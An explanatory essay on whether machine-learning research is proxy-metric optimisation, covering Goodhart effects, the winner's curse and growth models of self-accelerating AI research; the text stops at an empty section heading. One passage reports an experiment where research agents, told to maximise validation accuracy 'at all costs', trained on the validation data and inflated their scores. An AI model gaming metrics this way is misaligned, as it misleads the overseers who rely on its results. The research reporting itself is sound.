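# Can machine learning research be modelled as optimisation of proxy metrics, and its progress extrapolated?

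## The claim and what it assumes

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples. Researchers can rarely tell from theory which changes to a model or its training will help, so they work mostly by experiment. They try a change, measure the result and keep what works. They usually measure a *proxy metric*, a score, such as accuracy on a fixed test, that stands in for the capability they want. AI companies now use their own AI systems for a growing part of this work, and some forecasters think this is the start of very rapid progress. They reason that if research is a search for changes that improve a score, AI systems can run the search, and each improvement they find makes the next search faster.

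Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a detailed case for taking this possibility seriously. They expect AI systems to take over AI research before most other kinds of work, partly because it is digital and has "many clear measures of success". AI agents can test a change quickly, see the result and pick out the changes that speed up their own progress. In their account, the agents act as extra research staff and help build better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. Chan and colleagues call the evidence for this loop preliminary and list several frictions that could stop it. The strongest version of the claim drops these reservations. It holds that machine learning research simply is the optimisation of proxy metrics, that AI systems can do the optimising faster than people, and that extending the historical curve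 of progress to include the added speed gives a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

### One research cycle

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to learn more from the same text. She wonders whether the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, should fall more slowly towards the end of training. She edits the training code, waits for a slot on the company's chips and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. Then she compares their *validation loss*, the average prediction error on text she kept out of the training data.

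For a language model, that error is the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all positions in the text, where p is the probability the model gives to the word (or fragment of a word) that really comes next. A loss of 3.00 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5.0% for the right word, and a loss of 2.97 to about 5.1%. If the new recipe brings the loss down from 3.00 to 2.97, she keeps it; otherwise she drops it and tries something else. The gain is tiny but easy to see, and many such gains can add up.

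The small models are useful only for working out how best to train the model that customers will use. The computing power used for these trials is called *experiment compute*, and the computing power used to train the final model is called *training compute*. The final run can take three months or more, so no company can try every idea at full size. Researchers also compare models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Clark, reports that the best score on the benchmark's hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

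A *research cycle* consists of choosing an idea, coding it, waiting for compute, running the experiment, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next. Reading off the loss is easy, but interpreting it is harder because an improvement might come from a lucky random starting point, a bug, or test text that leaked into the training data. It might also be real but vanish in a larger model. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes interpreting unexpected results, choosing among ideas and allocating compute as work for research scientists, while research engineers mostly write code and keep experiments running.

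AI systems have so far taken over more of the engineering than of the decisions about what to work on. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. AISI uses the term only when no human needs to step in.

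### Where the argument comes from

The idea of a feedback loop is older than the benchmarks. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument does not specify how many experiments the better design would take, or how much harder the design after that would be. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast it as a question about how fast a mind's cognitive ability grows when the mind reinvests that ability in getting more of it.

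Machine learning researchers came to rely on scores for more practical reasons. In the 1980s, many computer vision specialists treated vision as a problem in applied mathematics. Methods that learned from large collections of images later overtook theirs, and much of the field adopted shared datasets. The best known is ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs on which researchers compared how often their models named the object correctly. Few of them needed a model to label photographs. They used ImageNet because models that did well on it tended to do well on other vision tasks, and because some techniques developed for images, such as shortcuts that let signals skip layers of a network, also helped with text and speech.

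A shared score lets researchers compare methods from different laboratories. A computer can calculate it quickly, whereas human graders are slow, expensive and inconsistent. It also detects small improvements that the next team can build on. But progress was not smooth, because new approaches occasionally made most earlier techniques obsolete, as deep learning did in vision and large pretrained models did in language.

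*Moneyball, Moore's Law, and the Inevitability of AI Progress* draws a much bolder conclusion from the record of benchmarks: given enough money and effort, current approaches can optimise towards any well-defined objective. Upadhyaya starts with o3, an OpenAI model that did unexpectedly well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which larger models and more training had brought diminishing returns. He argues that the training method had been the obstacle, and that researchers had mistaken this limitation for a fundamental barrier. He calls the AI industry a "meta-AlphaZero", after the DeepMind program that mastered chess by turning the rules of the game into a target for optimisation. He also draws a parallel with Moore's law, the 1965 observation that transistor density was doubling steadily, which became a target that chipmakers coordinated around. When heat blocked the usual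 route to faster chips, they turned to multi-core processors and three-dimensional transistors.

The parallel with chips also gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation. Chipmakers kept up their rate of progress by putting far more researchers on the problem, so the steady curve doesn't show the growing effort behind it. Upadhyaya acknowledges another limit, drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell. He gives scientific intuition as an example of a skill that no formal score can capture. If judging which experiments are promising is such a skill, his argument applies to a great many benchmarks but not to research itself.

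### The five premises

The step from "researchers improve scores" to "AI will improve ever faster" needs five premises:

1. Research has a measurable objective.
2. Gains on the proxy metric carry over to frontier models, the most capable of their time, and to useful capability.
3. Past gains follow a trend that forecasters can extend.
4. AI systems can run the search.
5. Nothing else in the research cycle sets the pace.

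Machine learning research has a measurable objective only if researchers use scores to choose what to do next, not just to report results. It would be good evidence for this premise if laboratories chose between projects by a score and seldom found reason to overrule it. One candidate for such a score is the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss. Toner and colleagues say that some companies track it and take a fall as a sign of algorithmic progress. It would count against the premise if researchers kept having to replace the score partway through their work, or if their most valuable decisions had no score at all. Toner and colleagues list designing benchmarks among the tasks of research scientists, so part of the research is deciding what to optimise. Scores also tend to become worse guides once people optimise them hard, which is known as Goodhart's law.

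An improvement has to carry over from small models to large ones, and from scores to something people can use. The best support for the first step would be a change that helps small models and then helps a frontier model by the amount a scaling law predicted. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. If the ranking of methods flipped as models grew, that would count against this step. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so a researcher who tested it only on very small models might have dropped it. If the second step holds, people's output at work should rise along with the scores, but Chan and colleagues concede that it sometimes doesn't.

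A trend is a better basis for extrapolation when forecasts made from it in advance have come true, and when the result doesn't depend much on which years or which metric the forecaster picked. For example, a model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to three months. Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend and forecast that by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete projects that take skilled people several months. Clark estimates that the horizon was about 12 hours in early 2026. Reaching a project of 500 working hours, or roughly three months, would take another 5.4 doublings, which is 16 months at the faster pace and 38 at the slower.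 The forecast also assumes that budgets, chips and staff keep growing as they did in the years used to fit the trend.

As evidence that AI systems can run the search, Clark cites a small optimisation problem. Anthropic asks each new model to make a program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. This is a *well-specified task*, meaning that somebody set the goal and the test for success before the work started. Clark thinks that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but that research seldom needs them, because the field mostly advances by scaling up a working system, finding out what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again.

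How far such results apply to AI research depends on what that research consists of. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that expecting substantial automation soon requires believing that AI research is largely work such as optimising software, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) saw engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The assumption that AI research is mostly this kind of work would have stronger support if AI systems chose their own experiments on an open question and found improvements that a company then used in its frontier models. Continued success only on tasks with a ready-made test would weaken it.

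The last premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a research cycle takes ten days, with four for coding, four for waiting for compute and running the experiment, and two for choosing ideas and interpreting results, an AI system that codes ten times faster cuts the cycle to 6.4 days, a speed-up of about 1.6. Instant coding would cut it to six days, and no further progress in coding could shorten it. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Evidence that researchers with capable AI assistants still queue for chips, or leave finished experiments unread, would weaken the premise. Evidence that useful results keep rising in step with the amount of AI labour, while experiment compute stays the same, would support it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They mention possible ways round the limits, such as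 extrapolating better from small experiments and repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting a long new training run, but say it is unclear how much these would help.

Even good data may not end the dispute. Toner and colleagues found that both camps at their workshop had explanations ready for contrary evidence. People who expect slow progress can say that each newly automated task was unusually easy to specify and grade. Those who expect fast progress can attribute a model's weakness to poor software tools and say the next version will fix the problem.

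### Three conclusions

Forecasters who accept some or all of these premises can reach three different conclusions. AI progress may continue at its present rate, it may speed up once and then hold the new rate, or it may keep speeding up because each gain makes the next one quicker to find.

Invented numbers can show the difference between a one-off speed-up and self-accelerating progress. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles every 12 months. At that constant rate, it reaches 8 times today's level after three years. If automation doubles the speed of research once, each doubling takes six months and efficiency reaches 64 times today's level in the same period. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Five doublings then take slightly more than three years, for a factor of 32, which is still behind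 the one-off speed-up. The self-accelerating case catches up about five months later and then grows much faster. Forecasters therefore can't tell the two apart from a large gain over a few years, and need to know whether the doubling times are still shrinking.

The conclusions also depend on different premises. Progress can continue at its present rate without AI systems doing any of the research, as long as the number of human researchers and the amount of compute keep growing and the trend holds. If good ideas are getting harder to find, automation might only maintain the current rate. Under Amdahl's law, we would expect a one-off speed-up if AI systems take over some steps of the research cycle while people or chips still limit the rest. Self-sustaining acceleration requires much stronger assumptions, because AI systems would have to keep speeding up progress without any growth in human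 labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

Full automation of AI research would not guarantee a self-sustaining speed-up. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle" in which AI systems do more and more of the research but capabilities still level off, because each round of improvement yields too little to drive the next. Clark forecasts a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved, but this forecast does not specify how fast progress would be afterwards. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, a finding quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. That doubling could come from a one-off speed-up, the start of a self-sustaining one, or sufficiently fast growth in spending on compute.

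## Theory of research as a search over a metric

Comparing two learning-rate schedules by their validation loss is a search in miniature. In the general case, let D be the set of designs a laboratory could try, where a design d might be a training recipe, a network architecture or a mixture of training data. Each design has a true value V(d), meaning what the laboratory would gain by using it in a full-size model. Researchers can't observe V(d) without paying for the full-size run, so they run a small trial and record a proxy score M(d). Then they apply a rule, and the simplest is to keep the design with the highest M. (A lower loss is better, so there M would be the loss with a minus sign.)

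Write S(d) for the average score a design would get if researchers repeated its small trial many times, and L(d) for its score at full size. With everything in the same units,

M − V = (M − S) + (S − L) + (L − V).

M − S is the effect of chance in a single trial, S − L is the effect of scale, and L − V is the effect of whatever the score leaves out. Repeating the trial reduces only the effect of chance. If M exceeded V by the same amount for every design, the designs would still be ranked correctly. The search can choose a worse design when M exceeds V by more for some designs than for others.

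### Conditions for a useful proxy

Keeping the design with the highest M reliably raises V if M measures the same thing throughout the search, each trial takes little compute, small and large models rank the designs in the same order, and M covers what matters.

In a test at Meta, a research agent improved with extra time only when its scoring stayed fixed. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran the agent on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. When the agent chose its own test data and reported its own scores, it averaged the 57th percentile of the contest rankings after 24 hours and was no better after 72. When the researchers fixed the test data and hid the answers, it rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th over the same period. Earlier work had attributed such stagnation to overfitting, in which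 a method fits the quirks of its test data. But choosing the final entry on the reused data worked almost as well as choosing it on fresh data, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues attributed the stagnation to inconsistent scoring instead.

Trials must also be fast enough to run in large numbers. On contests that need heavy training, the same team estimates that an agent that waits for each result before starting the next trial can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day. Ideas for whole research projects take even longer to judge. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* points out that evidence on such ideas is sparse and arrives long after they are proposed. A search over M therefore describes tuning a training recipe better than it describes choosing a research direction.

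How well small models predict the ranking of large ones depends partly on the benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares rankings from models of 60 million to 750 million parameters with the ranking at 1 billion. The rankings agreed more often on benchmarks where the spread between models' scores was large relative to the scores' random variation late in training. This signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the accuracy of the prediction, while neither the spread nor the variation was informative alone. The ratio is useful for choosing a benchmark, but the jump to 1 billion parameters is much smaller than the jump from a trial model to a frontier model, over which some methods change rank.

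Coverage is harder to check, because nobody has a complete list of what matters. For example, a search on validation loss alone will accept a change that lowers the loss slightly but doubles the cost of running the model. Researchers can add running costs to the score, but only if they think to include them.

### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's basic model, someone who cannot observe the goal accepts every option that scores at least c on the metric. Raising c means optimising harder, and the extreme case is to accept only the option with the best score. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

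In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so a high score is partly due to luck. This happens when a researcher trains one network from 50 random starting points and reports the best validation loss. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact metric can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, remarks that this kind of Goodhart also looks the easiest to correct. Anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the best one.

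*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a laboratory might train a reward model on ordinary answers to predict how highly people would rate them. If it then trains a chatbot to maximise the predicted rating, the chatbot may write answers unlike any that people rated, and the predictions for those answers may be wrong. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. An extremal failure is harder to predict because the relationship can change sharply outside the observed range while appearing to hold within it.

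In *causal* Goodhart, the metric and the goal are correlated until somebody intervenes on one of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party that has its own aims or responds to the incentive the metric creates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this effect out because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate the score, and warned that its fitted laws might break down once models could. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, provoked something close to it by telling research agents to "maximize validation accuracy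 at all costs" and giving them access to the individual validation examples. The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 recorded points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. These agents were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would cheat unprompted.

The harm a poor proxy does depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often the gap is extremely large. Software bugs can produce such gaps. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw faulty evaluation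 code give perfect scores whatever the data, which stopped all further progress because no correctly scored candidate could beat them. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains such a bug. A search over 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including at least one buggy candidate, but a search over 10,000 almost certainly will, and it will then select a buggy candidate as the winner. Speeding up a search without improving the checks could therefore make its results worse.

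### How much of the winner's gain is real

Even without bugs or changes of scale, the best of many results usually overstates the true performance of the method that produced it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) gives a typical case, the choice of hyperparameters, which are the settings that researchers fix before training. It notes that the bias is worst when many candidates perform almost equally well.

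In a simple model, a researcher measures 100 candidate changes to a training recipe and picks the one with the best result. The true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, and each measurement adds independent noise from the same distribution. The measured results then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 units. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen change appears to improve the recipe by an average of 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55 units. Since true effects and noise vary equally, on average only half of this, about 1.77 units, is real gain.

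Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula. If true effects have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is s²/(s² + e²). Averaging n runs of each candidate replaces e² with e²/n, which gives these values for the example:

| Runs per change | Total runs | Winner's observed gain | Winner's real gain | Real share |
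|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 80% |
| 16 | 1,600 | 2.58 | 2.43 | 94% |

Repeating runs makes the reported gain more accurate and helps researchers pick a better change, but the returns fall quickly. The first 300 extra runs add 0.47 units of real gain, and the next 1,200 add only 0.19. At 20 runs a day, the upper end of the estimate for an agent that waits for each result, the table's 100, 400 and 1,600 runs would take 5, 20 and 80 days. Researchers can save compute by repeating only the promising changes. Running all 100 changes once and the best ten another nine times each takes 190 runs and, by a rough calculation, yields about 2.3 units, slightly more than running all 100 four times.

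Testing more ideas also has limited returns. With one run each, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's real gain from 1.77 units to about 2.72, which is roughly 50% more improvement for a hundred times as much searching. A faster search helps much more if researchers adopt each winner and start again from there, because the gains can then add up. This holds only while new proposals remain as good as the old ones.

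Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. The first rewrite often helped, since the starting instruction was a single sentence. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. Assuming that the average change has no effect is therefore optimistic. If the average change in the example did one unit of harm, the best-scoring of 100 changes, each run once, would appear to gain 2.55 units but really gain 0.77.

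The loops also overstated their progress. When the program chose rewrites on 16 test questions, the final instruction's score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on 600 unseen ones by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions the excess was only 1 to 5 points, but each comparison took 16 times as much computation. The larger test also led to better instructions on the question-sorting task, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points to 24.2, but it made no clear difference on school mathematics problems. Better measurement only helps to choose among the improvements that have been proposed. Hu and Tang changed only written instructions, and a search over training methods might keep finding improvements for longer.

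Bertran and colleagues found far less overfitting to validation data in agents that did train models. On eight datasets, including image classification and language modelling, the agents' validation results stayed close to their results on unseen data, even after up to several hundred attempts. The researchers think this is because good strategies can be described briefly. They had one agent search for a strategy, compressed it into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments), and gave the prompt to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation data. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A prompt that short can specify an optimiser or batch size, but it is too short to encode the quirks of thousands of examples.

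A standard bound expresses the same idea. If a search can end in only N different ways and the test set has n items, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error rate differs from the true one by at most √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)), whichever way the search ends. Bertran and colleagues used this bound to certify progress. They told the agent only whether each attempt had beaten its previous best, and allowed it 50 attempts and at most seven improvements. There are about 14 million ways to place the seven improvements, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of N, so with 5,000 test items the gap is at most 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The observed gaps on five classification tasks were at most 1.9 points, and the agents did as well with yes-or-no feedback as with full scores.

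The two results are consistent, given the different sizes of the tests. Hu and Tang saw large overstatements with 16 questions, while Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples. Luck is therefore a manageable problem for laboratories that can use large test sets and repeat their runs. But in both studies the unseen data came from the same source as the test data, and the researchers compared models of the same size, so neither study could detect errors from scale or coverage.

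### When researchers change the objective

In the model so far, someone has already chosen M. But researchers also invent metrics, stop trusting them and replace them. Some good ideas also score badly on the metrics used at the time.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". For example, suppose a robot in a maze earns a higher score the closer it gets to the exit. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, maximising the score will lead the robot into the dead end, while the correct route may begin by leading away from the exit. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared this kind of search with one that rewarded behaviour unlike anything tried before. The search for novelty did significantly better, both in mazes and at making a simulated two-legged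 robot walk. This result may not carry over to language models. A robot can do only a limited number of things in a maze, so rewarding novelty soon leads to useful behaviour, but there are vastly more ways to train a language model badly, and each trial requires a training run.

Simple hill-climbing can work well on tasks with a ready-made metric. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six AI research agents on 18 machine learning tasks. A hill-climbing agent, which always built on its best result so far, did nearly as well as the best agent, which explored a tree of alternatives. Both were well ahead of the rest. The analysis suggests that hill-climbing works when improvements are plentiful and broader exploration works when they are rare. An agent that switched to exploring when its progress stalled beat all six, which fits this explanation.

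Machine learning has taken longer detours. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, recall that the field moved away from neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when they looked weaker on benchmarks than support vector machines, another kind of classifier. The LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, appeared in 1997 and attracted few citations for about a decade, but later powered voice assistants. Neural machine translation also existed in 1997, but statistical methods dominated the benchmarks for years afterwards. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network, did not claim better samples than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became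 one of the most cited works in the field.

Lotfi and colleagues call the loss of such ideas an "exaptation tax", after the biologists' term for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. They accept the objection that benchmark culture has been enormously successful, with AlphaFold and GPT-4 among its products, but reply that benchmarks could only select neural networks because some researchers had kept working on them through years of poor results. They also concede a second objection, that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost and that every example they give eventually succeeded. They compare their case to protecting biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential.

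The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how much progress comes from ideas that score badly at first. In several of them, the low scores also accurately reflected the idea's short-term value. Neural networks needed more data and faster chips to beat other methods, and they did so on benchmarks once they had both. In the notation above, V changed as hardware improved. A search that keeps only the current winners would still have dropped neural networks long before they became useful.

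An automated search can continue to build on some weaker designs. The agent in *AIRA2* maintains a population of solutions and randomly picks which to build on, giving higher-ranked ones better odds. With its developers' settings, the best of ten solutions would have a 45% chance of being picked each time, and the worst about one chance in 220,000. An approach that ranked last for a decade would need much better odds to continue being developed.

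A defender of the search model can accept all this and reply that a sequence of proxies can still be optimised. If scores on many tasks rise together, most of the work done to improve one metric will also improve scores on the next. Suppose the effects of changes on the old and new scores, each measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of ρ. The best of 100 changes, chosen without noise on the old score, gains 2.51 on that score and, on average, ρ × 2.51 on the new one. The average gain on the new score is 2.26 if ρ is 0.9, but 0.75 if ρ is 0.3. Capability indexes, which combine many benchmark scores into one number, also rely on scores moving together.

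The evidence supports the reply when the new metric measures much the same thing as the old one. Bertran and colleagues cite Recht and others, who followed the original procedures to collect new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another set of labelled pictures. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. A comparison across more than 100 Kaggle competitions likewise found little overfitting to the public leaderboards.

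A high correlation between two scores across existing models does not by itself show that a change chosen because it raised one score will raise the other. Bigger models with more training data tend to do better on almost everything, so scores can rise together because of size alone. Assuming that the change will raise both is the same causal mistake as rewarding long answers. A proper test would hold size and compute fixed, take the changes that researchers chose using the old metric, and measure them on a task designed afterwards.

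Choosing a metric can itself become a search. *Signal and Noise* in effect scores benchmarks by how well they predict results for larger models. An AI system could run that comparison as well as a person could, though it would still need some trusted result for the larger models. Lotfi and colleagues accept that decades of use have shown that capability benchmarks track real progress, though imperfectly. They worry mainly about safety and alignment, where people still disagree about what would count as success. The case for treating metric choice as a search is therefore strongest for capability, which is the subject of most forecasts of rapid progress.

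Replacing a metric also takes time, so Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose researchers work on one benchmark for 12 months and then need six more to agree on a better one. If AI systems cut only the first stage, to one month, that stage becomes 12 times faster, but the whole cycle becomes only about 2.6 times faster.

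## Growth models of self-accelerating research

A better training recipe raises a score, but it speeds up later research only if the laboratory can use it to do more research, for example by running more AI researchers on the same chips. Several groups have adapted economists' models of this kind of feedback to AI. Most of these groups hold the stock of chips fixed and look for the conditions under which progress would still keep accelerating, a scenario called a *software intelligence explosion*.

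### The growth equation and r

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute a laboratory needs to reach a given level of performance. Let R be the research effort it puts in each year. The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In its usual form,

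dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to find improvements twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency,

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β),

so if β is positive and effort stays constant, percentage growth slows as A rises.

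AI companies have avoided that slowdown by putting in more effort each year. For g to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must cancel the fall in A^(−β), so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is r, the *returns to research effort*. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative effort doubles.

If AI systems do all the research, effort no longer depends on hiring. Doubling A lets a fixed stock of chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If r is below 1, efficiency still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

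AI systems might also do only part of the work. Suppose a 1% rise in software efficiency raises research effort by p%. Then R is proportional to A^p, and progress accelerates only if r × p > 1. With full automation and no other limits, p is 1, and a shortage of people or chips makes it smaller. Forecasters disagree about the values of both r and p.

### Forethought's estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the Oxford research institute Forethought, Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with imaginary AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (an r of about 0.6), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (an r of about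 1.7), they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. All the doubling times then add up to eight months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. No real system could do that, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware.

Estimating r requires one growth rate for efficiency and another for effort. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has estimated it for several fields, and Eth and Davidson collect the results:

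| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |

They add a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, since the median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. They give image recognition more weight than the other fields because it is closest to frontier AI. For language models they had only a preliminary analysis by Epoch, which suggested that r was at least as high.

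Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures twice. They first raise them because efficiency estimates leave out new capabilities, as well as better prompting and tools, which multiply the gains from better training. Accounting for each omission might double the figures, which brings their best guess to about 1 to 4. They then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made the past gains while their compute was growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

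Even an r below 1 could bring a year of fast progress. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings give a gain of about 30 times in under a year. With r at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's more moderate forecast from March 2025, that one year would most likely contain about three years of AI progress, and possibly ten.

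### Compute as a second input

AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Economists often combine two inputs with a *constant-elasticity production function*. With L for cognitive labour and K for experiment compute, it is

R = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight α sets the importance of compute, and ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and plenty of labour can make up for scarce compute. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either limits the result. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α).

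To find the limit, set today's labour and compute both to 1, which makes R equal to 1. Keep K at 1 and let L grow without end. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, this is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could then make research only about 6 times as fast as today (taking λ as 1). With ρ = −0.2 the maximum is 2^5, or 32 times. The speed-ups at smaller amounts of labour are:

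| Labour, relative to today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no maximum | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch used that study to argue that a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson says economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times.

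These maximums depend heavily on the assumption of equal weights. If a company minimises its costs, α is compute's share of its research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, α would be about two thirds, and the maximum would fall from 5.7 to 2.8 times at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 times at ρ = −0.2.

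Acceleration would also stop long before research reached its top speed. In this model p is labour's share of the sum in brackets, which starts at 0.5 with equal weights. If ρ is 0, p stays at 0.5, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. This is the same as halving r and comparing it with 1, so Eth and Davidson's cut for fixed hardware matches this case. If ρ is −0.2, p falls to 0.39 once labour has grown tenfold and to 0.20 once it has grown a thousandfold, when r would have to be above 5 for progress to keep accelerating.

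Even if r were 4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range before that cut, acceleration would end once labour reached 243 times today's level, with research about 8 times as fast. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to supply orders of magnitude more labour than human researchers soon after full automation. The first wave of AI researchers could therefore take labour past that level, producing a large one-off speed-up but no further acceleration.

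### Evidence from AI companies' spending

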